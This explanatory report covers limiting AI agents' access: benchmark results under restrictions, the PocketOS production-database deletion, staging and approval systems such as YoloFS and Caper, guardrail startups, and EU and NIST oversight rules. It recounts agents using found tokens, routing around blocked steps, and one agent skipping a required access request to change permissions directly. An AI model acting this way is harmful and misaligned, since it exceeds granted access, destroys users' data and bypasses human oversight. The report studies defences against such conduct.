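Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much agents lose under restrictions like those that companies use. In August, they reported results for 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task at each of three levels:

- **Control:** the agent has full administrative rights, an open network and a writable disk.
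- **Non-root:** the agent loses its administrative rights, but the network and disk stay open.
- **High:** the agent has no administrative rights, can reach only 205 approved domains and can write only to a small set of folders.

At the high level, every model succeeded less often and cost more to run:

| Model | Change in success rate (percentage points) | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
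| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

These three models had the extreme values. Each ran in a particular harness, so the differences don't come from the models alone. With only three attempts per task, small differences mean little.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible at the high level because the rules forbade something the task required. The average success rate on the other 82 fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the drop was already present at the non-root level, where the rate was 66.9%. Terminal-Bench normally gives agents full control of their containers, so ordinary work on an application may be less affected by losing those rights.

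The losses were also concentrated in the 32 tasks where the strict rules ruled out the benchmark's reference solution and the agent needed a different one. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, success hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). Before restricting an agent, a company could check whether its usual methods for routine jobs would still work under the new rules.

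Blocked agents rarely gave up. Most of the extra failures came from running out of time or finishing with a wrong answer. On one task, compiling a program, the success rate stayed at 84%, but the median cost nearly tripled because the agent built its own tools from source or found substitutes. Such persistence is harmless in a test container, but at PocketOS an agent that ran into a login problem used a token it had found elsewhere. Blocking one route may therefore do little if the agent can find other credentials.

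Davidovich and colleagues enforced the limits without telling the agents about them. An agent that knew the rules from the start might waste less effort, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't measure how much harm the limits prevented. They work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the experiments.

### Credentials, environments, delays and backups

A scoped credential limits what the agent can do on someone else's server, which a sandbox on the laptop can't control. The server checks each request against the rights attached to the key. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the user's real GitHub key. It holds a substitute that works only with a proxy, so a leaked substitute would be of little use elsewhere. The proxy adds the real key and passes the request on only after checking, for example, that the agent is pushing to the agreed branch.

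A short-lived credential expires after a set time or at the end of a session, which reduces the number of working keys left in old files. Cowork's virtual machine gets a token for one session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login. But expiry offers no protection while the key still works, and a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, could finish before the key expires.

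Narrow credentials take time to set up, and the agent fails whenever a job needs a right that nobody included. They also can't prevent mistakes within the rights they grant. For example, an agent with permission to update customer records can write the wrong address into all of them.

Separate environments let the agent work on a test copy, so that its mistakes affect the copy instead of the live system. Replit introduced this separation after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. A company using this approach has to pay for the second copy and keep it similar enough to the live system for test results to apply there. Alexey Grigorev had kept two sites in one setup to save money. The separation fails if a key in the test environment also works on the live one, and it stops protecting the live system when tested changes go to production.

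With delayed deletion, the service marks data as deleted and removes it later. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway's 48-hour delay now comes with an instant undo. The provider has to store the data for longer, and the customer has to notice the loss before the delay ends. The delay doesn't cover data erased from inside a database, because the volume itself isn't deleted.

A backup protects against more kinds of damage, provided the agent has no key that can delete it, so it should be kept in another account or with another provider. After the PocketOS incident, sungkhum asked Railway about its plans in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and one person replied that they had already added a second backup of their own. Backups take up storage, and somebody has to test that they restore. Anything that changed since the last copy is lost.

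### PocketOS, step by step

At each step of the PocketOS deletion, a limit could have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse:

| Step | Limit that would have helped | Person needed? | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox without access to that file, or no token stored there | No | Many sandboxes let the agent read widely |
| It sent a request to Railway's API | A network limit that excluded the API | No, unless the sandbox offers exceptions | The test environment was on Railway too, so the task may have needed the API |
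| Railway accepted the token | A token that could edit domains but not delete volumes | No | Railway didn't offer one |
| The request reached production | A separate production account, with its keys stored elsewhere | No | No help if the token belonged to that account |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A 48-hour delay | Yes, to undo the deletion afterwards | Customers lose service until somebody does |
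| The listed backups went too | A recent backup under different keys | Yes, to restore it | Newer data is lost |

Somebody would have had to set up each of these in advance, but after that a person would have been needed only for recovery, not to judge the agent's request when it arrived. Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left plenty of time.

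Limiting the token's permissions is the most precise way to stop this deletion, because editing domains doesn't require permission to delete data. Railway offered tokens limited to one environment, but one would have helped only if that environment wasn't production. Delayed deletion would have required the least foresight from PocketOS, because Railway could have turned it on for every customer, as it later did.

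A confirmation step in the API might not have helped, because the agent could have sent the confirmation too. To involve a person, the service would have to ask through a channel the agent can't use, such as a prompt on the owner's phone.

### YoloFS holds changes until a person commits them

Staging applies the idea of delayed deletion to every file the agent changes. The agent works on what looks like the real disk, but its changes go to a separate store. YoloFS, a Linux filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, works this way.

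They give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust, in a project with a malicious dependency:

1. The dependency's script tries to read the user's SSH key. YoloFS pauses the script and asks the user about that file, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. The user refuses.
2. The script also changes some of the user's files. YoloFS puts these changes in the separate store, so the real files stay as they were.
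3. After the command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent what changed and what the user refused. The agent recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and chooses a different dependency.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

The protection in step 2 works without approval, but finishing the job still requires it. YoloFS replaces many approval prompts for commands with one review of their results and a few prompts about sensitive files.

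Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code on YoloFS in 11 small projects where a routine command secretly did damage. Claude noticed and undid the damage in eight projects, but accepted the changes as normal in the other three. For example, a deploy script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and Claude took this to be part of deploying. The real files were still intact, but the user would have had to spot the problem in the final review.

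On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone and 0.4 for Codex. Each task was a single file operation. A day's work would produce a much longer list of changes, which people may skim as they skim prompts. YoloFS covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a request to a cloud service.

### Caper runs the command first

Wu and colleagues introduced Caper in October 2026. It uses a model to decide after each command, based on the record of a trial run in the agent's container, instead of waiting for a person to decide at the end of the session.

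The record shows whether `make clean && make` is harmless or destructive in a given project. In the harmless project, it lists deletions in `build/`, which match the user's request to remove build files, so the approver should allow them and Caper keeps the result. In the destructive project, it lists deletions in `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and Git history. The approver should block these, and Caper then restores the snapshot it took before the command.

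Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on the SABER tasks and on YoloFS-Ext, which contains 102 tasks with hidden damage and a harmless version of each.

| | SABER: tasks that ended in harm | YoloFS-Ext: tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
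| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

None of the six did better than 14.8% on SABER or 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. Caper's 95% confidence intervals don't overlap with those of its nearest rival on either set, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Caper's approver and the substitute classifier in the auto mode runs both used GPT-5.6 Luna, which makes the comparison between the two methods fairer. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm on SABER fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, a smaller gain than the table suggests.

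The YoloFS figures need more caution. Wu and colleagues reproduced only the parts that the agent sees, and counted damage in the state that would go to the user for review. Their count therefore includes harm that a careful user could still have rejected. Their version also blocked nothing, so it seems to have left out the questions about sensitive files. The figures are a better measure of how well an agent undoes its own damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

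In another test, the main benefit of running the command was fewer needless blocks. When a model predicted the effects by reading the scripts, the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the approver was given the observed effects instead, it blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins, but 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

With Caper, the agent finished 48.6% of the SABER tasks without harm, compared with 57.4% when it had no approver, partly because Caper made it stop or decline more often. Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to make a decision, and the model calls cost about 1.9 cents per task instead of 0.6. Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext themselves, around the kind of hidden harm that Caper is designed to reveal.

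Rollback can't undo effects outside the container, so Caper switches the network off during the trial. A malicious program could behave well during the trial and do damage later, and neither set of tasks includes an attacker who tries this.

### Whether to give agents dangerous access at all

Willison would rather keep dangerous access away from agents altogether. An agent that has no key to production can't damage it, however clever or mistaken the agent is. Anthropic's statements partly support this approach. The company says that protection based on a model's judgement will never be 100% effective, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

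One argument against strict limits is that useful agents need some of this access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. That access is now routine, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. Anthropic sells these agents and gives no figure for the gain. But Davidovich and colleagues found that strict limits made some tasks impossible and others more expensive, and their tasks didn't include running a live service.

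The two positions are closer when applied to a particular job. An agent that repairs a test environment doesn't need a key that can delete production data. An agent that investigates a fault in production may need to read the database but not write to it. Anthropic says companies can deploy read-only agents far more broadly. If the agent has to make a change, it can often do so through a narrow service like the GitHub proxy.

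Even carefully chosen access tends to grow. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders or network addresses. But each "always allow" click widens those boundaries, and no product had a systematic way to narrow them. So a company would have to review an agent's access regularly, much as it should when an employee changes jobs.

These limits can do less when an agent's job is to change production systems. Amazon's engineers wanted Kiro to make changes to a live system. Without permission to delete, it couldn't have deleted and recreated the environment, but it might also have been unable to make a legitimate repair. A backup can restore lost data, but it can't prevent an outage or make a leaked key secret again. For such jobs, a company still needs a person or a model to check individual actions.

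## What are companies selling to restore the checks?

Companies are selling software that checks an AI agent's actions before they reach a business system. Most of these products use written rules or a model to decide whether to allow an action, and a person reviews it only when a rule requires it. Investors put well over $100 million into such products in 2026, but the sellers' announcements include almost no information about how often the products miss a dangerous action.

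### Gateways between agents and tools

A gateway is a server that an agent's calls must pass through to reach a database, a payment service or a mailbox. Many gateways rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Obot AI raises $35M to help companies manage standardized access* (2025) describes the protocol as a universal interface between language models and outside systems. Because the tools share one interface, a company can check calls to all of them in one place.

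Mintive, formerly MintMCP, sells such a gateway. Administrators choose which tools each role may use and can switch off destructive ones. According to Mintive, each agent gets its own identity and credentials, and every logged call can be traced to a person, an agent and a model. This could solve the problem of Copilot Studio agents running with their creator's rights. If the sales manager's agent has its own identity with read-only access to orders, a colleague can't use it to change them.

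Archestra is an open-source platform for agents that handle sensitive data. Its chief executive, Matvey Kukuy, promises in Tech.eu's *Archestra.AI raises $10M to unlock next-gen agentic use case* that agents can work with legal and personnel data, and talk to people outside the company, without leaking any of that data. The article reports no test of this very strong promise. Anthropic's Cowork leaked files through an address that Anthropic had approved.

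Some gateways instead check requests to the models themselves. The one that Actualyze AI (2026) announced in August ties each request to a person and a team, inspects it, charges it to a budget and records it. The inspection could catch a customer's bank details in a prompt. But a command to delete data goes from the harness to the database, so a company would need a gateway on that route as well.

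### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop's support agent wants to refund $180 for order 7731. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 alone, requires a supervisor's approval up to $500, and refuses anything larger. The steps below adapt a workflow from Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, in which an employee asks for access to a dashboard:

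1. The agent sends a refund call to the gateway. The gateway identifies the agent by its own credential and the customer by the signed-in support session.
2. The gateway looks up the policy. This agent may use the refund tool, the order belongs to this customer, and $180 needs a supervisor. It would have allowed $60 at once and refused $900.
3. The supervisor receives a message with the order, the customer and the amount, and approves it. The approval covers this refund only, so a different amount would need a new one.
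4. The gateway issues a token that expires within minutes and permits one refund of $180 on order 7731. The payment service accepts it once.
5. The gateway logs the agent, the customer, the supervisor, the rule it applied and the result.

If the payment goes through but the reply gets lost, the agent will probably try again. In the original workflow, the receiving system returns the first tracking number for an identical retry and creates nothing new. Doing the same here would keep the shop from paying twice.

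All of this works only if the agent can't reach the payment service another way. The workflow's author once tested an agent that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. PocketOS's agent also had a direct route, because Railway accepted the token the agent had found. A gateway wouldn't have stopped that deletion unless somebody had also removed the token or blocked the route.

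### Approvals that the agent can't give itself

The supervisor's approval is worthless if the agent can press the button. Several companies therefore sell approvals that require something only a person has.

Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes two products meant to restore approval checks. In HYPR's AgentPass, an agent starts with no permissions and can use only the tools that its human supervisor's role allows. A gateway keeps the company's real credentials and issues short-lived tokens for particular tools. The supervisor has to approve sensitive actions with a passkey, a cryptographic login key that they unlock on their own device.

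AgentPass can also find coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on employees' computers. On Macs it can route the agents' traffic through the gateway and block it, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what the agents do. A company whose developers use Windows might therefore have a good record of a deletion but be unable to prevent it.

Proof, an identity company, moves the check to the service that receives the request. Under its x401 protocol, a website or API can require evidence of who approved an action before carrying it out. The agent shows the user the request, the user approves it with a biometric check, and a key in protected hardware signs the approved terms. The service can then verify the signature itself. x401 protects only the services that adopt it, but if Railway had required it for deleting volumes, deleting Jer Crane's database would have taken his signed approval as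 well as the token.

Yubico's latest hardware key, the YubiKey 5.8, can prove that a physically present person approved a specific action, according to an article excerpted by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. Yubico has also worked with IBM and Auth0 on a design that lets agents act alone most of the time but calls for verified approval when the stakes are high, according to IBM's Naveen Kaul and his co-author.

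NanoCo, another startup, uses a simpler check. When its agent tries to send an email or delete a file, a person gets a card in Slack or WhatsApp to approve or reject the action. Fortune (2026) reported in May that no AI takes part in the approval step. Employees can tighten their company's policy but can't loosen it.

A signature proves that somebody approved an action, but they may not have read it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack in which criminals send one login request after another until the victim taps "approve". Touching a security key takes more effort than clicking, so people may pay more attention, or they may get used to it. To find out, HYPR or Proof would need to run an experiment like Anthropic's, with dangerous requests mixed in among ordinary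 ones.

### When each step is allowed but the sequence isn't

A support agent may need permission to read customer records and to email people outside the company. An agent with both permissions can read one customer's record and email it to a stranger. IO+'s *Keeping AI agents in check* (2026) uses this kind of leak to explain a product from the Dutch startup Kyvvu that compares each action with everything the agent has already done in the task.

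| Action | Checked by itself | Checked against earlier actions |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer 4410's record | Allow | Allow, and note that the task now involves personal data |
| Email customer 4410 | Allow | Allow |
| Email any other outside address | Allow | Block, or ask a person |

The rule in the last column has to check who receives the email as well as the order of events. A rule that checked only the order, such as "no outside email after reading a record", would stop the leak but would also prevent the agent from answering customers' questions about their own accounts.

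Kyvvu's rules are fixed policies that a compliance officer can read, and the company says that the same input always produces the same verdict. An agent can't get an exception by arguing for one, as it might if a model made the decision. But the rules cover only the sequences of actions that someone anticipated. If an agent copies a record into a shared document and emails a link, a rule about sending records may not match. A check that looks back over one task also might not connect a record that one agent reads on Monday with an email that another agent sends on Tuesday.

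Arcjet claims to make that connection. According to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*, its product links an agent's actions across sessions. Its policies, which run before and after a call, can cap the value of a refund or restrict who receives an email. Arcjet sends its decision to the company's application, which can stop the action, ask a person or explain the problem to the agent. Developers have to make sure the application carries out the decision.

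In Alexey Grigorev's case, the deletion also resulted from a series of steps that each seemed reasonable. A fixed rule against `terraform destroy` would have stopped it. A subtler rule would have had to connect the command to the agent's earlier replacement of the state file, and few people would probably have written that rule before the accident.

### Filtering what agents load, and watching what they do

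AIR sells a filter for the plugins and "skills" (packages of instructions and code that add abilities) that agents load, many of which come from strangers. It checks them continuously and blocks malicious instructions before the agent reads them, according to Under30CEO. AIR catalogued more than 17,800 public add-ons with about 6.7 million installs, and found some that impersonated Anthropic and OpenAI and could run any code on a company's systems. Under30CEO doesn't report how many of the add-ons were malicious.

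A filter like this guards against planted instructions, so it would not have helped PocketOS or SaaStr, where nobody planted any. Such attacks were also uncommon in Zhong and colleagues' reports of file damage.

Opsin looks for agents whose permissions, tools or behaviour don't fit their purpose. It covers agents that employees build in Microsoft Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini. If an agent built to summarise contracts can also delete them, the security team can remove that permission before the agent uses it. Opsin's description is less clear about whether the product can stop an action already under way.

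Pretxt, which opened to early customers in November, tries to correct an agent while it works. A company describes in plain language how the agent should behave, and Pretxt steers the agent back if it skips a step or promises an unapproved refund. Pretxt argues that blocking an action stalls the job until a person steps in. It also says its supervision lets companies give agents powerful tools "even in the absence of granular access controls". That use is risky because the agent still has the access if the supervisor misses something.

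### What the sellers have shown

Buyers can check many of the features. Archestra publishes its code, Kyvvu makes its source code available, and a Mintive customer can quickly test whether the gateway blocks a tool that an administrator has switched off. It is much harder to tell whether the products prevent accidents.

Among these companies' announcements, only Pretxt's includes a before-and-after test. Pretxt used AutomationBench, a set of support workflows from the software company Zapier, and reports that the share of agent actions that broke company policy fell from nearly one in five to zero. The press release doesn't give the number of actions. Zero violations in 100 actions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. The release also doesn't include how much legitimate work Pretxt interrupted or how many jobs the agents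 finished, which matters because a product that stopped every action would also have zero violations.

Kyvvu reports that it reaches a decision in under a millisecond. Speed matters if the software checks every action, but fast, consistent decisions can still be wrong, because software that applies a bad rule will make the same mistake every time.

Mintive has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls over a period of months. The audit provides independent evidence about how Mintive protects its own systems and its customers' data, but it doesn't measure how often the gateway lets a harmful call through.

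The customer numbers also come from the sellers. Inc. Russia reports that Mintive has gained more than 50 customers since February, and Archestra's chief executive claims that its team of seven has four Fortune 500 companies as customers. Kindo, which sells a control centre for agents, says its revenue grew by about 800% in 2026 but gives no starting figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Kindo Raises $30 Million to Give Enterprises Central Control Over AI Agents* (2026) notes that Kindo supplied the information for the story. These figures suggest that companies want such products, but they don't show that those customers have had fewer accidents.

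None of the announcements includes a miss rate or a false-block rate from an independent tester. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least published miss rates for their approvers, though their tests have weaknesses. A company choosing a guardrail product could run its own trial, for example by giving an agent a copy of the company's systems and a token like the one at PocketOS, then counting the harmful actions the product fails to block.

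### The money, and the platforms

The table gives the dates on which the companies or the press announced each round.

Runlayer aims to govern how every employee of a company uses agents (Fortune, 2026). Canyon Code, a startup, manages how several agents work together (SiliconANGLE, *Canyon Code closes on $5M pre-seed round*, 2026).

| Company | Date in 2026 | Round | Total raised, if reported | Source |
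|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyon Code | 26 May | $5 million | – | SiliconANGLE |
| Archestra | June | $10 million | $13.5 million | Tech.eu |
| Runlayer | 24 June | $30 million | $42 million | Fortune |
| Actualyze AI | 3 August | $7 million | – | Actualyze AI |
| Kyvvu | 18 August | €1 million | – | IO+ |
| AIR | About August | $50 million | – | Under30CEO |
| Opsin | 15 October | $21 million | – | Opsin |
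| Pretxt | 17 November | $5 million | – | Pretxt |
| Kindo | 1 December | $30 million | $57.6 million | Los Angeles Times |
| Mintive | Month unclear | $7 million | $11 million | Inc. Russia |

The nine funding rounds in dollars total $165 million, about 30% of which went to AIR. Investors were interested before the accidents of 2026. Obot raised $35 million for an open-source gateway in September 2025, seven months before the PocketOS deletion.

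Investors also make many of the forecasts. Sander Vonk of Volta Ventures, which backed Kyvvu, expects a control point of this kind to become "a hard requirement" for running agents at scale. He may be right, but he has a financial interest in customers believing him.

Independent companies may struggle if AI and cloud platforms include the same functions. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already offer tools for managing agents, according to Inc. Russia, which also counts more than 40 startups in the field from the Y Combinator accelerator alone. Anthropic and OpenAI also build approvers and administrator controls into their coding agents. In September, Nvidia announced an open-source platform that combines monitoring, restricted workspaces and access control, according to IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*.

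Archestra's Kukuy argues that large companies don't want to depend on Anthropic or OpenAI alone to keep agents safe, partly because they fear being locked in to one supplier. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for a company that uses Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT together. One supplier's settings may not cover another's agents, and three separate logs make it harder to trace what happened. A supplier also has a conflict of interest when it checks its own agents.

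But the independent companies need the platforms' cooperation. Arcjet, for example, can use records from Anthropic's Compliance API, and Anthropic could change what that API provides. Basic logs and lists of allowed tools seem easiest for a platform to copy. Rules that cover agents from several suppliers, or approvals that an outside service can verify, seem harder to replace. Larger companies may buy some of the startups, as Cisco bought Metacloud, an earlier cloud business from the founders of Actualyze AI.

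Some buyers may not need a new product. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that companies can build a sandbox from ordinary firewall rules and network separation. Under30CEO advises most small companies to start by listing their agents and what each one can reach, which takes an afternoon.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulation, as well as accidents, gives companies a reason to buy these products. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, according to the text reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Article 14* has the current text, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Kyvvu already advertises its records as helping to meet the oversight requirement.

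The July amendments postponed this duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, instead of 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that rejects job applicants could fall under Article 14, but one that pays refunds or repairs a test environment probably wouldn't. The duty wouldn't obviously have applied to any of the agents in the accidents described earlier.

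Even where it applies, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. According to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people in charge must be able to override or reverse the system's output and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

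A log of every action can't by itself meet the oversight duty in Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists record keeping as a separate requirement of the Act. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a company that uses a model to approve actions would still have to give somebody the means to step in.

Article 14 also touches on approval fatigue by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts this duty mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's experiment supports the point about context, since a warning in the manual about bias wouldn't have shortened the testers' long queue of prompts.

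### Standards, auditors and insurers

In the United States, NIST is working on guidance for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February 2026, began this work by proposing a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The August post followed, advising companies to give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and to avoid relying too heavily on human approval.

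On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes rise, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and admits that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

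The gateways on sale, as their sellers describe them, match much of this list. NIST plans to build example systems in its laboratory from commercial products and publish the details. That would give buyers an account from someone other than the seller, though a working example wouldn't show how often such a system fails.

The principles are guidance, and so is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six national cybersecurity agencies published on 1 May. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes the agencies' advice to "limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". Zuplo acknowledges that such documents don't bind most teams, but expects corporate security reviews to follow them by the end of the year.

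Auditors may create a more immediate need. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company that seeks certification has to show an auditor evidence that it meets the standard. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) interprets the standard to mean that a company should register its agents, review them periodically, retire those it no longer needs, and be able to trace every meaningful action to a specific identity. A gateway's log would help with the tracing, but the standard doesn't prescribe a particular product.

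The evidence on insurers is weaker. Under30CEO predicts that they will start asking about agent controls in their security questionnaires "over the next few quarters", but names no insurer that has done so.

Government agencies are also buyers, and their officials disagree about how much human oversight agents need. At an October event covered by MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cutbacks. He would restrict what agents can access, monitor them continuously and have them report back to employees afterwards.
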